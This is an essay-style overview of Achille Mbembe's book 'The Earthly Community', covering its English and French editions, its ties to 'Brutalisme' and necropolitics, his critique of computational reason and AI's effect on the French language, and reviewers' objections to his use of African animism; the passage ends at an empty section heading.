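# Achille Mbembe's "The Earthly Community": Digital Technology and a Shared Planet

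## The book, its editions and its relation to "Brutalisme"

"The Earthly Community" is a philosophical essay by the Cameroonian historian and political theorist Achille Mbembe about the relation between people, machines and the planet they share. Mbembe argues that computation now binds the whole Earth together and treats life as material for calculation. He contrasts this with African animist thought, in which objects, animals, plants and spirits share vital force and agency with humans. He draws from it an ethics in which nobody owns the Earth and everyone has a right to live on it. Mbembe has used the title for several texts, in two languages, and their contents differ.

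Mbembe (born 1957) grew up in a Catholic family in central Cameroon. French troops killed his uncle in 1958, seconds before they shot the independence leader Ruben Um Nyobè, as Kevin Okoth recounts in *The Pessimist's Optimist* (London Review of Books). Mbembe wrote his master's thesis on the anticolonial uprisings of the 1950s. His university in Yaoundé let him graduate but never examined the thesis, and he continued to work on the subject in Paris, where he completed a doctorate in 1989. He taught in the United States, directed a pan-African social science council in Dakar from 1996 to 2000, and then moved to the University of the Witwatersrand (Wits) in Johannesburg, where he is research professor of history and politics. His best-known earlier books are *On the Postcolony* (in French, 2000), about autocrats and their subjects in independent African states, and *Critique of Black Reason*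 (in French, 2013), about race as a product of slavery and capitalism.

### One title, several texts

The title *The Earthly Community* first appeared in October 2021, on a short essay in "Coloniality of Infrastructure", a series on the art and architecture platform e-flux. In the essay, Mbembe (2021) describes a humanity that looked to machines for salvation and contrasts it with old African cosmogonies in which power meant making room for others. He ends with a "We" that includes viruses, oceans and machines as well as people.

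A year later, V2_, a centre for art and media technology in Rotterdam, commissioned and published Mbembe's book *The Earthly Community: Reflections on the Last Utopia* (2022) in Steven Corcoran's English translation. It has 144 pages. The French book, La Découverte's *La communauté terrestre* (2023), came out after the translation, going on sale in Paris on 16 February 2023. It has a little over 200 pages.

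The English edition of "The Earthly Community", published in Rotterdam, differs from the French one, published in Paris, in more than language. Oliver Coates (2025), in *Achille Mbembe, Brutalism, translated by Steven Corcoran*, reviewed the English and French editions of both this book and its predecessor. He found long parallel stretches in the two versions of "The Earthly Community", but also passages in a different order, text that appears only in the English, and in some places new subsections and chapter titles. Neither edition is therefore reliable evidence for the wording of the other. Jörg Theis translated the French version into German for the Berlin publisher Matthes & Seitz.

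Mbembe used the title *The Earthly Community* again on 5 June 2024, for the lecture he gave in Bergen as winner of Norway's Holberg Prize. He offered his audience "a set of footnotes and rejoinders" to three and a half decades of writing (Mbembe, 2024). He spoke about his childhood in Cameroon, about South Africa after apartheid and about war, and turned to the Earth itself only towards the end. The lecture is useful for understanding how he sees the path that led to the book, but it is a poor substitute for reading the book.

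Duke University Press is scheduled to publish another edition, *The Earthly Community*, on 11 May 2027. Corcoran is again the translator, and the book is 184 pages long. Duke does not specify which text Corcoran has translated. The greater length and missing subtitle suggest the French book, though a revised version of the Rotterdam text would also fit. References to a 2024 Duke edition of *The Earthly Community* confuse it with Mbembe's *Brutalism*, which Duke published in Corcoran's translation in January 2024.

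### Necropolitics

In the preface to *Die terrestrische Gemeinschaft*, Mbembe calls the book the last part of a trilogy. The first part was *Politiques de l'inimitié* (2016), published in English as *Necropolitics* (2019), and the second was *Brutalisme* (2020). He writes that all three are meant to provide an intelligible inventory of the main forces now transforming the living world. He builds the third on ideas from the first two and largely assumes that readers know them.

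Necropolitics is Mbembe's term for power exercised by deciding who may live and who is exposed to death. He developed it in response to the French philosopher Michel Foucault's concept of "biopower", the techniques with which modern states manage the health, births and lifespans of whole populations. Mbembe argued that biopower explains public health administration much better than it explains slave plantations, colonies or camps, where rulers governed through death and the threat of it. They could rule this way without killing everyone, by holding people in conditions so bad that they had, in his phrase, "the status of the living dead". He also applied the German jurist Carl Schmitt's idea that the sovereign is whoever can suspend the law in an emergency to the colonies, where he argued that suspending the law was the ordinary way of ruling.

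In the Bergen lecture, Mbembe connected necropolitics to ecology through forms of war that ruin the places where people live: uranium munitions, white phosphorus, the toxic dust of razed cities, and fires that fill the air with hydrocarbons. Such warfare destroys a population through its soil, water and air. He said that necropolitics gets its "catastrophic weight" from this merging of harm to bodies and harm to the ground into a single process.

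### The argument of "Brutalisme"

The second volume takes its name from the architecture of raw concrete. In an interview shortly after publication, New Frame's *Africa* (2020), Mbembe explained that builders apply force to concrete to give it a lasting shape, and that he thinks the present age treats human bodies in the same way. He called brutalism a programme of "reducing all that exists to the category of objects and matter" and making it calculable. Specifically, he uses the term for the unceasing extraction from bodies and the Earth driven by digital technology and finance.

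The philosopher Thibault Tranchant gives the clearest account of Mbembe's argument in *Achille Mbembe, Brutalisme* (2020). Mbembe starts from the claim that economic, digital and biological reasoning, which used to be separate, have now combined. Digitisation is the technical basis for this, since it turns social relations into something a computer can process. The old distinctions between natural and artificial, or between means and ends, then no longer apply, because technology begins to manufacture nature as well as use it. Mbembe finds the prototype in the colony, where Europeans took apart bodies, territories and ways of life and reassembled them for their own use. On this view, what enslaved and colonised Africans went through was an early form of what now threatens most of humanity.

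Migration is Mbembe's main example. Schmitt argued that every legal order rests on a first seizure and division of land, which he called the *nomos* of the Earth. Mbembe accepts the link between law and seizure but thinks that states now seize people as well as land. A border used to be a guarded line, but states now pursue unwanted travellers far beyond it, using databases, camps and agreements with other governments, so that some people carry the border in their own bodies. Mbembe calls this process "borderization", and its victims are people the economy has no use for, even as cheap labour.

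Reviewers admired the book's reach but had trouble with its method. Mbembe gathers examples around a central image without weighing them against counterexamples. Tranchant notes that one could accuse him of picking only the phenomena that suit him, but answers that the book is an act of imagination meant to make an epoch visible. That answer is fair, but if brutalism is an image, readers cannot learn from the book how far the process has gone or where it has failed.

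Tranchant's other objection is more serious. He suspects Mbembe of inventing an African tradition after the fact, as a neat opposite to Western metaphysics. This reminds him of "ethnophilosophy", the practice of crediting a whole people with one collective philosophy. The Belgian missionary Placide Tempels did this for Bantu speakers in 1945, and many African philosophers have argued against the practice for decades. Even if the tradition is genuine, people who believe that all beings are fluid and connected can still maintain a rigid social hierarchy. Tranchant points to the Kurukan Fuga charter, a West African text that some present as an African route to human rights, but which sets out a society divided into ranks.

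Frieda Ekotto's review of the English translation, *A Dream of Another World*, complains that reading the book is at times like "scrolling through some sort of academic darknet". She also finds that Mbembe looks to Africa for help but pays little attention to what African artists are making, and names the novelist Akwaeke Emezi and the collagist Wangechi Mutu among those already working on the questions he raises. This criticism seems right about living artists but less so about literature. In *Ré-enchanter l'Afrique*, an interview about the book in Multitudes, Mbembe drew on two older novelists, the Nigerian Amos Tutuola and the Congolese Sony Labou Tansi, to explain where new utopias might come from.

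Okoth's review in the London Review of Books is the harshest. He calls the book self-indulgent, notes that passages from earlier works reappear almost word for word, and is astonished by how much depends on the goodwill of the West. Mbembe wants Europe to own up to what it took from Africa, but he offers little on what Africans should do if Europe refuses.

### From diagnosis to alternative?

The distinction between "Brutalisme" as a description of the problem and "The Earthly Community" as a proposed remedy holds only to a limited extent.

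Much of the remedy that "The Earthly Community" proposes is already in "Brutalism". The third chapter of "Brutalism" sets digital technology beside African animism, and the eighth discusses the African objects held in European museums and what a truthful restitution would demand. According to Ekotto, Mbembe closes with a politics of reparation and an Earth that no one can exclusively possess, which is nearly the thesis of the later book. In *Achille Mbembe, Brutalism*, Luca Bertocci reads the whole book as constructive and finds in it a "concrete utopia" built on African ideas of circulation and of energies that bind people together. His criticism is the reverse of Okoth's. He wishes Mbembe had begun with the hopeful part and had acknowledged that existing technology might hold some promise of its own.

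The later book continues the critique made in "Brutalisme". Mbembe opens the French version with poisoned water and air, the concentration of wealth in a few hands, and an age of "combustion of the world", a phrase from "Brutalisme". Schmitt's *nomos* returns in the first chapter, the second is about seizures of land, and a section of the fourth is titled "techno-molecular colonialism". The headings turn mainly to community, a right to a future and the repair of the world only in the last two chapters and the conclusion.

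Mbembe does not claim to have changed direction. In the preface, he describes the book as a weaver's work, composed over many years. He writes that he takes up earlier intuitions "almost stone by stone" and repeats, develops and extends them, sometimes verbatim. He thus presents as his method the repetition that irritated Okoth in the previous book.

The Earth, however, has a more central place in *The Earthly Community* than in *Brutalisme*. Mbembe says in the same preface that his earlier books were mostly about the "world" that humans make and fight over, and that the Earth entered his work only with *Politiques de l'inimitié*. In *The Earthly Community*, he defines the Earth as a living body on which all other life depends, distinct from both the world and a plot of ground. This idea came at the end of *Brutalisme*, but here it is the premise from which he reasons about who may live where.

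The pandemic probably contributed to this. "Brutalisme" appeared in February 2020, weeks before Covid-19 reached Western Europe, and became one of the most widely read books in French during the lockdowns. Ekotto still thought it read like a book from before the pandemic. By October 2021 Mbembe was listing pandemics among the main agents of historical change, and viruses among the beings humans must learn to live with.

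Tranchant observed that Mbembe called for a "democracy of the living" in "Brutalisme" but left open what institutions it would need. Whether "The Earthly Community" describes those institutions is a fair test of the later book, and a better one than whether it is more cheerful.

### Who has taken notice

"The Earthly Community" has received modest scholarly attention. Xavier Luce reviewed the French edition in *La Communauté terrestre, par Achille Mbembe* (2023), which appeared in *Continents manuscrits* within weeks of the book's publication. A second review, *La communauté Terrestre et l'incalculable* (2023), followed that December in *Caietele Echinox*, a journal from Cluj, Romania. In a joint review published in February 2025, Coates was sympathetic overall but questioned Mbembe's reliance on colonial ethnography for his African material.

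A small art publisher released the English edition, and some of its readers came from the art world. V2_ ran an online discussion of it with another Dutch arts organisation and asked participants to bring their margin notes. The discussion was part of a series that includes Baltan Laboratories' *Marginalia #4*.

Mbembe has since won two prizes, neither of them for this book. The Holberg jury honoured his pioneering work in history and political theory as a whole. He received the Spinozalens, a Dutch prize for thinkers, in The Hague on 24 November 2025. Spinozalens' *Achille Mbembe* gives the official theme that year as "future-proof solidarity". The jury, led by Huub Dijstelbloem of the University of Amsterdam, praised his work for addressing this theme rigorously and innovatively. The jurors wrote of his "barely contained anger" about neocolonialism, digitalisation, climate change and racism,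 and of a hope that comes from the African continent. The belief that the book's title was the prize's theme can be traced to Spinozalens' own notice for a lecture Mbembe gave at KU Leuven three days after the ceremony, which called "The Earthly Community" the theme for 2025.

The prize brought the book new readers. According to SPUI25's *Achille Joseph Mbembe*, the Amsterdam publisher Boom timed a Dutch translation, *De aarde als gemeenschap* ("The Earth as Community"), to coincide with the award. In January 2026 Radboud Reflects, the public programme of the university in Nijmegen, held a book club evening on the book.

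## Computation and the planet

In "The Earthly Community", Mbembe treats tools and machines as part of the Earth, along with rocks and animals, so his account of the planet is also an account of computing.

### The planetary

In *How To Develop A Planetary Consciousness*, an interview with the magazine Noema, Mbembe uses "the planetary" to mean the Earth and everything that exists on it. This includes the planet's rock and molten interior, plants, animals, minerals, and the "artifacts and things and tools we have invented". He also calls this whole *le vivant*, the living world, in which he includes inanimate things and, following precolonial African thought, spiritual energies. In his view it changes constantly and is not heading towards any final state, so he rules out an "Omega Point", the Jesuit palaeontologist Pierre Teilhard de Chardin's term for a last moment of unification.

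Planetary entanglement is the condition in which human, biological, geological and technical processes have become inseparable. Mbembe takes part of this idea from the historian Dipesh Chakrabarty, who argues that human history and the Earth's history have become one. Mbembe adds that people now carry in their bodies risks that used to fall on particular classes, or on what others called "races". He stops short of endorsing the claim by his friends, the anthropologists Jean and John Comaroff, that the rest of the world is becoming like Africa. He says only that insecurity has spread well beyond the people who used to bear it, which is compatible with some people still bearing much more of it than others.

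Globalisation usually means the growth of trade, finance and communication across borders. Mbembe's definition of the planetary in the Noema interview implies a broader scope, since a history of globalisation can leave out microbes and magma. He does not contrast the two ideas there himself, and they overlap, because he speaks of "planetarization" as a process and names capitalism as one of its main drivers.

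Laura Ilea (2025), in *Algorithms, Necropolitics, and the Ethics of the Passerby*, draws on the literary scholars Elizabeth DeLoughrey and Gayatri Spivak to contrast globalisation and planetarity more sharply. On this account, globalisation is what people see and celebrate, while planetarity includes what stays out of sight. Nuclear testing in the Pacific illustrates the difference. The powers that ran the tests gained high-speed cameras, colour film and radiotherapy, while the islands were left with radiation, traces of which are now in everyone's bones and teeth. The example is a good one, but Ilea does not show that Mbembe himself draws the distinction this way.

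### Three processes

In his 2019 essay "Bodies as Borders", Mbembe named three "mega processes" that are remaking humanity and the planet. The abstract, which Grácio (2025) reproduces, lists them as corporate sovereignty, a "computational speed regime" and a dialectic of entanglement and separation. In plainer terms, technology firms and finance have gained power that once belonged to states, computers have changed the pace of life, and borders have hardened even as connections have multiplied.

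On corporate power, one of the Noema interviewers asks Mbembe about a proposal by the Chinese philosopher Zhao Tingyang. Zhao thinks a true world politics should start from systems that already have worldwide power, such as finance and the internet, because the United Nations rests on nation-states. Mbembe partly agrees, because states depend on telling members from outsiders, whereas anyone who can buy or sell belongs, in principle, to the market. But he says these same systems have helped turn the world into "a burning house", and he asks, without answering, whether people can rely on them to learn how to share it.

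In the Bergen lecture he adds that value extraction is moving to digital platforms, and that people have almost come to treat the market as the only way of establishing what is true. In *Digitality and Decolonization*, a response to Mbembe, the anthropologist Victoria Bernal (2021) warns that new technologies may concentrate power faster than decolonial projects can dismantle the old hierarchies. If she is right, a politics of repair could achieve its own aims and still not keep up with these new concentrations of power.

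For Mbembe, technological escalation is mainly about time. In a 2020 interview with the French online journal Mediapart, which New Frame published, he describes a "computational turn", in which material production becomes digital and the economy starts to act on the nervous system. He calls the resulting experience of time "chronophagic", or time-eating, because people lose their sense of the future, forget the past and are left with a stream of noise. Speed also becomes a resource in struggles over sovereignty. He also claims that nothing human now lacks a digital double, which is too strong. He was more careful a year earlier in "Deglobalization", which Eurozine carried in English. There he wrote that capital and quantification have reached every sphere of life, but unevenly, and that in many parts of the world capital operates mainly by proxy. Very poor people in those places see a world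 on screen that has little to do with where they live.

The abstract of "Deglobalization", quoted in Geographical Imaginations' *Borderization and bombs*, describes an instantaneous digital world running up against "the old world of bodies and distances". States respond by using technology to put a border everywhere. In *The Global Present*, published by the Museum of Modern Art in New York, Mbembe presents this as a contradiction within globalisation, in which goods move more easily while people find it harder and harder to move. The equipment he lists in "Necropolitics" includes drones, satellites, infrared detectors, biometric controls and microchips that hold personal details. Connection and separation thus rely on much the same technology, since a network that clears a payment in seconds can also carry an order to an officer to turn someone back.

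Mbembe's answer is a universal right to mobility, but in the 2021 e-flux essay he predicts that the worse borders protect people from pandemics and other calamities, the more people will want them. He offers no evidence for this prediction, and borders do not always fail. New Zealand kept Covid-19 out for long stretches by closing its border.

### The critique of computational reason

Computational reason means treating matter, life and conduct as things for machines to measure, predict and process. Mbembe never makes his case against it in one place, but his points form a single argument.

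Mbembe begins with the present extent of calculation. People have always calculated, but in the Noema interview he calls this extent an "event". His main example is biology, where algorithmic forms of intelligence have developed alongside genetic research. He thinks the resulting methods of prediction are "treating life itself as a computable object". In the Bergen lecture he repeats the passage almost word for word, but adds matter and the Earth to what is treated as computable.

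A biologist can model a cell without claiming that the cell is nothing more than the model, but Mbembe thinks that in practice modelling tends to lead to that claim. In the Mediapart interview he says people now believe that everything, including consciousness, comes down to matter, that artefacts can organise everything, and that anything can become an artefact. He calls this reduction brutalism. On this view, human beings look like products of technology, whose desires others can anticipate and whose behaviour they can fix in advance.

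Mbembe says in Bergen that people increasingly dismiss the idea of life as an "open, non-linear and exponentially chaotic force", which he thinks is a mistake. In the e-flux essay he writes that the computational world will abolish "neither chance, nor risk, nor calamity", and will produce calamities of its own. He expects some to come from ground and seabed that people have drilled and hollowed out, and others from the way people treat other species.

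This is the weakest part of the argument as a description of science. Meteorologists compute the weather while treating it as chaotic, and they give forecasts as probabilities. Mbembe does not name a scientist who denies that life is open. He is more convincing about governments. The essay describes heavily armed, paranoid powers that claim to protect their people from every contingency, and a government that promises this leaves no room for chance.

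Mbembe also thinks that people have stopped treating the purpose of technology as a political question. In the Noema interview, he says they still discuss technology as a force that changes the world, but have separated that discussion from any argument about what the change means. Ilea finds the same point early in the French edition of "The Earthly Community". If he is right, whoever builds or buys a system gets to set its purpose by default.

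The last step in the argument connects computation to necropolitics. Mbembe uses "the incalculable" for what has a value that no measure can capture, above all the Earth. Near the end of the Bergen lecture, he calls for a new boundary between the calculable and the incalculable. In the same sentence, he mentions the boundary between what people deem worthy and what they deem worthless, "and therefore dispensable". He seems to mean that whoever draws the boundary decides which lives count, but he does not develop the idea beyond that sentence.

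It is also hard to tell whether being measured or going unmeasured is more dangerous. Officials may discard whatever they cannot measure, such as a migrant for whom the economy has no use. But slave traders put a price on every captive, and that did not protect anyone. Mbembe says that black life under slavery was "both indispensable and expendable". Both cases make sense if the danger lies in having *only* a measured value, since a price can always fall to nothing. This would also explain why Mbembe places so much hope in what nobody has yet measured. He tells Mediapart that Africa is a reserve of strength for the whole Earth partly because so much of it still escapes calculation and appropriation.

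### Capture, speech and the wish to leave

Mbembe writes in the e-flux essay that a new way of ruling is taking hold, "government by capture", which works through the "continuous annexation of life flows". He attributes it to "mutant powers" but gives no example. He says it is distinctive because history and speech hardly exist for it. A ruler who governs by law has to address people, who can answer back, whereas a system that takes a traveller's fingerprints does not need to hear from the traveller. The biometric border therefore looks like a case of capture, though Mbembe does not use it as one here. He thinks capture is limited by flesh, blood, microbes and viruses, and by an Earth that changes on a geological timescale.

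The loss of speech troubles Mbembe elsewhere too. In Bergen he borrowed a contrast between artefacts and speech from the French palaeontologist André Leroi-Gourhan, and said that artefacts may be close to a definitive triumph, with people about to hand over to machines most of the faculties that reason was supposed to embody. In the French book, Ilea reports, he calls "the exhaustion of the history of the word" very probably the defining event of the age. In the lecture he adds that this is happening while states and others try out "killing projects" on migrants, refugees and stateless people. He does not explain how the two are connected, though one possible link is that people cannot plead with a calculation as they can with an official.

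Ilea also quotes the book's image of technology as something that "tends to become a second body of the Earth – a thermal machine". A thermal machine, such as a steam engine, turns some heat into work and loses the rest. The image presents technology as a physical layer over the planet that consumes energy, which usefully counters talk of a weightless digital world. Mbembe writes that people will have to destroy living things each time they produce or rearrange living things, and that technology will have been both the instrument and the stage of this tragedy.

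According to Ilea, Mbembe argues in the same pages that technology takes over the functions of religion, magic and art, and becomes a kind of last universal religion. Mbembe made this comparison in more detail in *Meditation on the Second Creation*, another essay for e-flux, where he argues that the technological remaking of the body borrows the central ideas of Christianity, including the incarnation, the resurrection and even the Eucharist.

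The promised salvation is escape into an artificial nervous system or to another planet. Mbembe rejects both, and notes that China has taken up such dreams as eagerly as the West. In the Mediapart interview he described emigration into space as a form of secession by the rich, who would leave if they could and would admit no poor people to their colonies. He objects that the artificial body refuses to accept its own fragility and "unrelentingly harvests all the material of the living world" to keep itself going. Both objections are to the motive for escape. In the 2021 essay he does not consider whether a settlement elsewhere might protect humanity from extinction, or whether it could be open to everyone.

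### Instruments of liberation

In the Bergen lecture, Mbembe asks for an ethics that would turn "instruments of calculation into instruments of liberation" and invent "different modes of counting". He is not calling for less technology. He told Mediapart that a critique of reason is different from a war against reason, and that people need their critical faculties more than ever when reason is under siege. His Multitudes essay "Afrocomputation" traces Africa's enthusiasm for communication technology to its precolonial imagination.

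He says almost nothing about what these would be, and he ends the lecture a few sentences later without naming anything to measure or anyone to measure it. He might want people to count different things, such as damage to soil and air that company accounts leave out. Or he might be content with the existing measures if different people controlled them. The first would reform accounting and the second would redistribute power, so someone could support one and oppose the other. A better way of counting the Earth would also be in tension with his idea of the incalculable, because it would still count what he says no measure can capture. The London Review of Books mentions an old complaint that Mbembe writes at a "frustrating level of abstraction", and the complaint is fair here.

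Ilea offers one way to fill the gap by reading technology in Mbembe as a *pharmakon*, a Greek word for a drug that is both poison and remedy. Her main source is "Necropolitics", where Mbembe writes of Frantz Fanon's "pharmacy" (Fanon was a psychiatrist and anticolonial thinker from Martinique). That makes it weaker evidence for what Mbembe thinks in "The Earthly Community". Her clearest case is borders. Technology seems to her the only workable tool for governing movement across them, but it also spreads the anxiety that leads a society to give up liberty for security. She follows the German philosopher Martin Heidegger in rejecting both a blind push forward with technology and a helpless revolt against it.

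This fits Mbembe's refusal to attack reason. But Ilea says far more about the poison than about the remedy. She responds to the harm with hospitality, solidarity and an "ethics of the passerby", none of which is a technology. Her nuclear example is also a problem for the metaphor, because a drug helps or harms the patient who takes it, whereas radiotherapy benefited the metropoles and the fallout landed on Pacific islanders. When one group gets the remedy and another gets the poison, who has the power to decide matters more than the dose.

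### AI and the French language

Mbembe mentions AI briefly in several of these texts. He says in the Noema interview that technologies are "moving toward general intelligence and self-replication", and in Bergen that some objects are now "vested with intentions". He is interested in what people do to one another and to the Earth through calculation. He does not ask on either occasion whether people could lose control of these technologies, or how governments should regulate the companies that make them.

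Mbembe became more concrete in an essay on language, *La langue française à l'ère de l'automatisation intégrale*, which the Paris review Le Grand Continent published on 13 October 2026. The journal Critical Inquiry published Carolyn Shread's translation, *The French Language in the Era of Total Automation*, on its blog on 7 December.

Mbembe bases most of his argument about AI on the history of the French language. In 1539 Francis I ordered that legal documents in his kingdom be written in French clear enough to need no interpretation. Mbembe argues that a king can make his subjects change dialect but cannot spread that dialect around the world, although national myth credits Francis with the later success of French. Sailors, traders, teachers, missionaries and colonial armies spread it. Africans then "conquered" French by working out what they could get from it and making it their own. Local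 languages did not die out, and they and French enriched each other through borrowing.

This is why Mbembe expects "creolization—more so than multilingualism". In creolization, languages mix and change each other instead of existing side by side. The mixing began under colonial rule and continues with new energy, which he credits to the power and resilience of the indigenous languages.

Mbembe thinks AI is one of three developments that will shape this future. He says Big Tech is pursuing the "total automation of existence" and wants to replace social organisations and institutions with connected objects, services and apps. He points to free translation tools such as Google Translate and DeepL. Language learners can also use automatic grading systems, and ChatGPT as a personal tutor that gives instant feedback, corrects errors and suggests things to write about. He thinks these tools affect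 speaking, reading and writing, and change both the language itself and how people teach it. They also influence how people around the world acquire linguistic skill, which he regards as a form of capital. According to the essay's headnote, the big companies' easy multilingualism does nothing to sustain people's relation to the world.

The claim about what Big Tech wants is the least well supported of these. Mbembe states it in one sentence and does not quote any company. Little depends on it, because a chatbot can change how people write regardless of what its makers intended.

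His history suggests a more specific worry than the one about automation. He calls mobility a precondition for the migration of languages, because languages travelled with people who settled among strangers and had to make themselves understood. Machine translation lets people communicate without meeting or leaving their own language. Combined with hard borders, it could produce a great deal of multilingualism but very little creolisation. A tutor that corrects errors may also discourage creolisation, since many creolised expressions are errors by textbook standards. Mbembe's forecast therefore assumes that African speakers will adapt these tools to their own use, as they did with French.

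## African animism and digital technology

Mbembe expects Africans to adapt digital tools to their own use, partly because he thinks many African societies never drew a firm line between people and things, and that computers now blur that line for everyone. Anthropologists have long called this view of objects animism. Mbembe uses the word too, though he thinks early anthropologists misunderstood what they saw.

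### Vital force and the making of a person

Mbembe encountered these ideas as a boy in Cameroon. In the Bergen lecture he recalls going to ceremonies, listening to elders, and learning about healers, diviners and objects that gave people power. The people around him took for granted that every being comes into existence through its relations with its surroundings and with other creatures, and they didn't debate what makes humans unique. His apprenticeship was short and unfinished, but he says these ideas "reemerged with force" in "The Earthly Community".

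In the Noema interview, Mbembe finds similar ideas among the Dogon of Mali, the Yoruba of Nigeria and communities in the Congo Basin. All of them, he says, give a central place to a vital breath that creatures both draw individually and share. In the e-flux essay, he adds that every living thing must die but can, for a time, host "animic substances", and that to live is to activate these substances and pass them on. The community that shares the breath includes ancestors, spirits, plants and objects.

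On this view, a person is formed over time. Mbembe draws on the anthropologist Jane Guyer, who studied wealth in Equatorial Africa. She found that people there thought abilities came first, and that someone could become a "real person" by strengthening them. In Mbembe's account, a powerful person knew the forest, its soils and animals, and the night world of the occult, and could knot and bind materials so that opposed forces worked together. Such a person shared agency with things instead of acting alone.

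Mbembe also takes the idea of life as risky exposure to the unknown from *The Palm-Wine Drinkard* (1952), by the Yoruba novelist Amos Tutuola, in which a man goes looking for his dead palm-wine tapster. The novel's most famous episode also illustrates the composed person. In it, a handsome "complete gentleman" walks home from market, returning his rented body parts and paying for each, until only a skull remains.

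Objects in this world act on people and can bring death as well as life. According to the e-flux essay, power meant "making room for the Other" by forging alliances with other forces and giving up violence and the claim to own, which Mbembe calls disappropriation. In the Noema interview, he adds that no imbalance of power is complete, because something that looks weak can still affect something strong.

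Mbembe had described old African power quite differently in an earlier essay for the Johannesburg newspaper Mail & Guardian, *The digital age erases the divide between humans and objects* (2017). He wrote that the ultimate power was to "capture the power inherent in every single matter and being". By 2021 he was using "capture" to name a new and oppressive way of ruling. Each description may be true of a different society, or of different people in one village, but he presents each as the old African view. The 2017 version seems closer to his memories of Cameroon, where people lived under constant threat of attack and believed that someone could trick death into taking another person instead.

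### "Digital before the digital"

Mbembe connects this metaphysics to computing in the 2017 essay, where he asks why phones and screens have such a hold in Africa. One practical reason he gives is that hard circumstances have forced people to repair and improvise constantly, and in the big cities they take discarded things apart and weld them into new ones.

Mbembe argues that older African societies faced a volatile future, so they valued the ability to repurpose whatever they had. They treated objects as flexible living beings, and tools as interfaces through which people could reach beyond the visible world. People also added the properties of animals, plants and things to their own humanity. Modern Europeans dismissed this as childish. Now digital devices have become extensions of their users, much as African traditions anticipated. Mbembe concludes that the precolonial world "prefigured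 the digital, or was digital before the digital".

The "or" in that sentence joins two claims, one much stronger than the other. If Mbembe means that precolonial Africans literally had digital techniques, he needs examples of people storing or processing information in discrete symbols. Yoruba Ifá divination is one such example. The diviner makes eight marks, each single or double, which gives 256 possible figures and is literally a binary code. But the essay does not mention Ifá or any similar technique.

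Mbembe also makes the causal claim that electronic media "speak almost unmediated to this archaic unconscious". Supporting it would require evidence that people with these traditions took to phones faster than others, or used them differently, after allowing for price and the scarcity of landlines. He had been more cautious shortly before, in his 2016 Abiola Lecture to the African Studies Association in Washington. There, in a passage Bernal quotes, he said only that it is "as if" the internet were speaking to this unconscious.

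An analogy needs less evidence, because the likeness only has to be real and informative. *The Afridigital*, an essay on African speculative fiction, quotes a passage from the English edition of "Brutalism" in which Mbembe repeats the slogan and describes the spirit of the digital as "flexibility, adaptability, and aptitude for constant innovation". That likeness is real but not very informative, since merchants and sailors almost anywhere have these traits. Comparing a ritual object to a phone is better, because both connect their user to an unseen realm and change what the user can do.

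The slogan is also a provocation that challenges the assumption that Africa is always catching up with technology from elsewhere. The anthropologists Newell and Pype (2021), in *Decolonizing the Virtual*, credit Mbembe with reversing that story. A provocation can succeed without proof about who adopted phones and why, but it still needs a sound comparison. The evidence supports the slogan as an analogy, but Mbembe goes beyond what he shows when he writes of an unconscious.

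### People who wish to be objects

Halfway through the 2017 essay, Mbembe changes tone and warns that the fusion of people with their devices, which he calls "a return to animism", endangers emancipation. He argues that modern struggles for freedom have rested on the principle that a person is not a thing. Slave traders violated that principle, and in Bergen he said that countless people have fought to be more than objects. He asks, but does not answer, what will become of politics if people now want to be objects, or want objects to have the same rights as humans.

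Mbembe blames capitalism for much of this. Newell and Pype point to the opening of *Critique of Black Reason*, where he writes that capitalism and animism have "finally merged". They explain the merger through digital code. Software turns experience into numbers that companies can sell, while images acquire an energy of their own and people become "animate things made up of coded digital data". In the newspaper essay, Mbembe argues that companies also shape desires and colonise the unconscious. They exploit people's old wish to watch themselves, which began with the mirror and which tiny cameras now satisfy without limit.

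Mbembe's metaphysics treats the boundary between persons and things as porous, but his politics of freedom depends on that boundary. He could argue that people can treat things more like persons without treating persons more like things. He did not make that argument in 2017, when he listed rights for objects among his worries. Four years later, in the e-flux essay, he welcomed objects and machines into his new "We".

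He can do so because he distinguishes caring for objects from extracting from them. *'Like knowledge, ignorance is a form of power'*, an excerpt from "Brutalism" published in the Johannesburg Review of Books, describes how digital reason treats the world as "an immense reservoir from which to draw" and counts knowledge only if it helps someone drain, drill or sell. Its ultimate ambition is to abolish all mystery. The e-flux essay finds an example of care in old African arts and techniques, in which Mbembe sees the repair of the world as work that never ends. People in those traditions owed a "debt of life" and tried to increase the reserves of life that they drew on.

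Extraction means using up the other party and trying to know everything about it, whereas care means replenishing it and leaving part of it unknown. By this standard, a street repairer who fixes a discarded phone comes closer to care than a company that designs phones to be thrown away.

The distinction is useful, but it does not separate African practice from commerce. The repairer charges for the work, and Newell and Pype note that many inventors in Africa's workshops and hackathons want to become millionaires like Mark Zuckerberg. Mbembe himself called the old African world "transactional", and Tutuola's gentleman paid rent for his limbs.

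### The Dogon, Tutuola and "ancient Africans"

Mbembe's evidence about the past is the weakest part of his argument. Coates objects that Mbembe, in the French edition of "The Earthly Community", takes his account of Dogon thought from colonial ethnography and risks ignoring later criticism of ethnographers such as Marcel Griaule and Michel Leiris. The problem is serious in Griaule's case because the Dutch anthropologist Walter van Beek, who did long fieldwork among the Dogon decades later, could not find the elaborate creation story that Griaule had published.

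Coates also thinks Mbembe reads Tutuola's fiction as a guide to "African" myth in general, an approach that critics of the novelist have explicitly challenged. Coates objects to this generalisation, but he accepts that the anthropologist Francis Nyamnjoh has persuasively drawn philosophy from the same fiction.

Mbembe writes of "the ancient Dogon" and "the animist metaphysics of ancient Africans", and Coates asks what period "ancient" refers to. Without dates, readers cannot tell whether a belief is older than the Atlantic slave trade or comes from an elder's conversation with a colonial ethnographer. The difference matters a great deal for the claim that Africa was digital *before* the digital.

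In a note early in the French book, Mbembe warns against generalising about beliefs from particular scholarly descriptions, and he has long criticised colonial writers for portraying Africa as timeless. He also described "Brutalisme" as a "fresco", as distinct from sociology, political economy and history, and Coates thinks the description could apply to the later book too. A fresco can leave things out, but Mbembe said this one was rooted in the "socio-ethnographic", so it matters whether the ethnography is right. The warning in the note also helps little, because the main text goes on to speak of "ancient Africans".

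Mbembe's best evidence comes from his own youth and from Guyer's research, both of which concern Central Africa. In *Dazzled by New Media*, the anthropologist Geschiere (2021) shows how much this limits the conclusion. He finds Guyer's work illuminating for the region's forest societies, where ambitious men rose by combining local prestige with the new opportunities of European trade. It is less helpful for the Bamileke chieftaincies of western Cameroon, only a few hundred miles away, where a small elite still guards secret knowledge and a rigid hierarchy surrounds the chief.

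Geschiere also finds open, hybrid forms of knowledge in Melanesia, Mongolia and the Amazon. The outlook Mbembe describes is therefore not unique to Africa, and not all Africans share it. Mbembe partly accepts that it is not unique to Africa, since the e-flux essay compares African ideas about persons and things with Indigenous American ones.

### Responses to the Abiola Lecture

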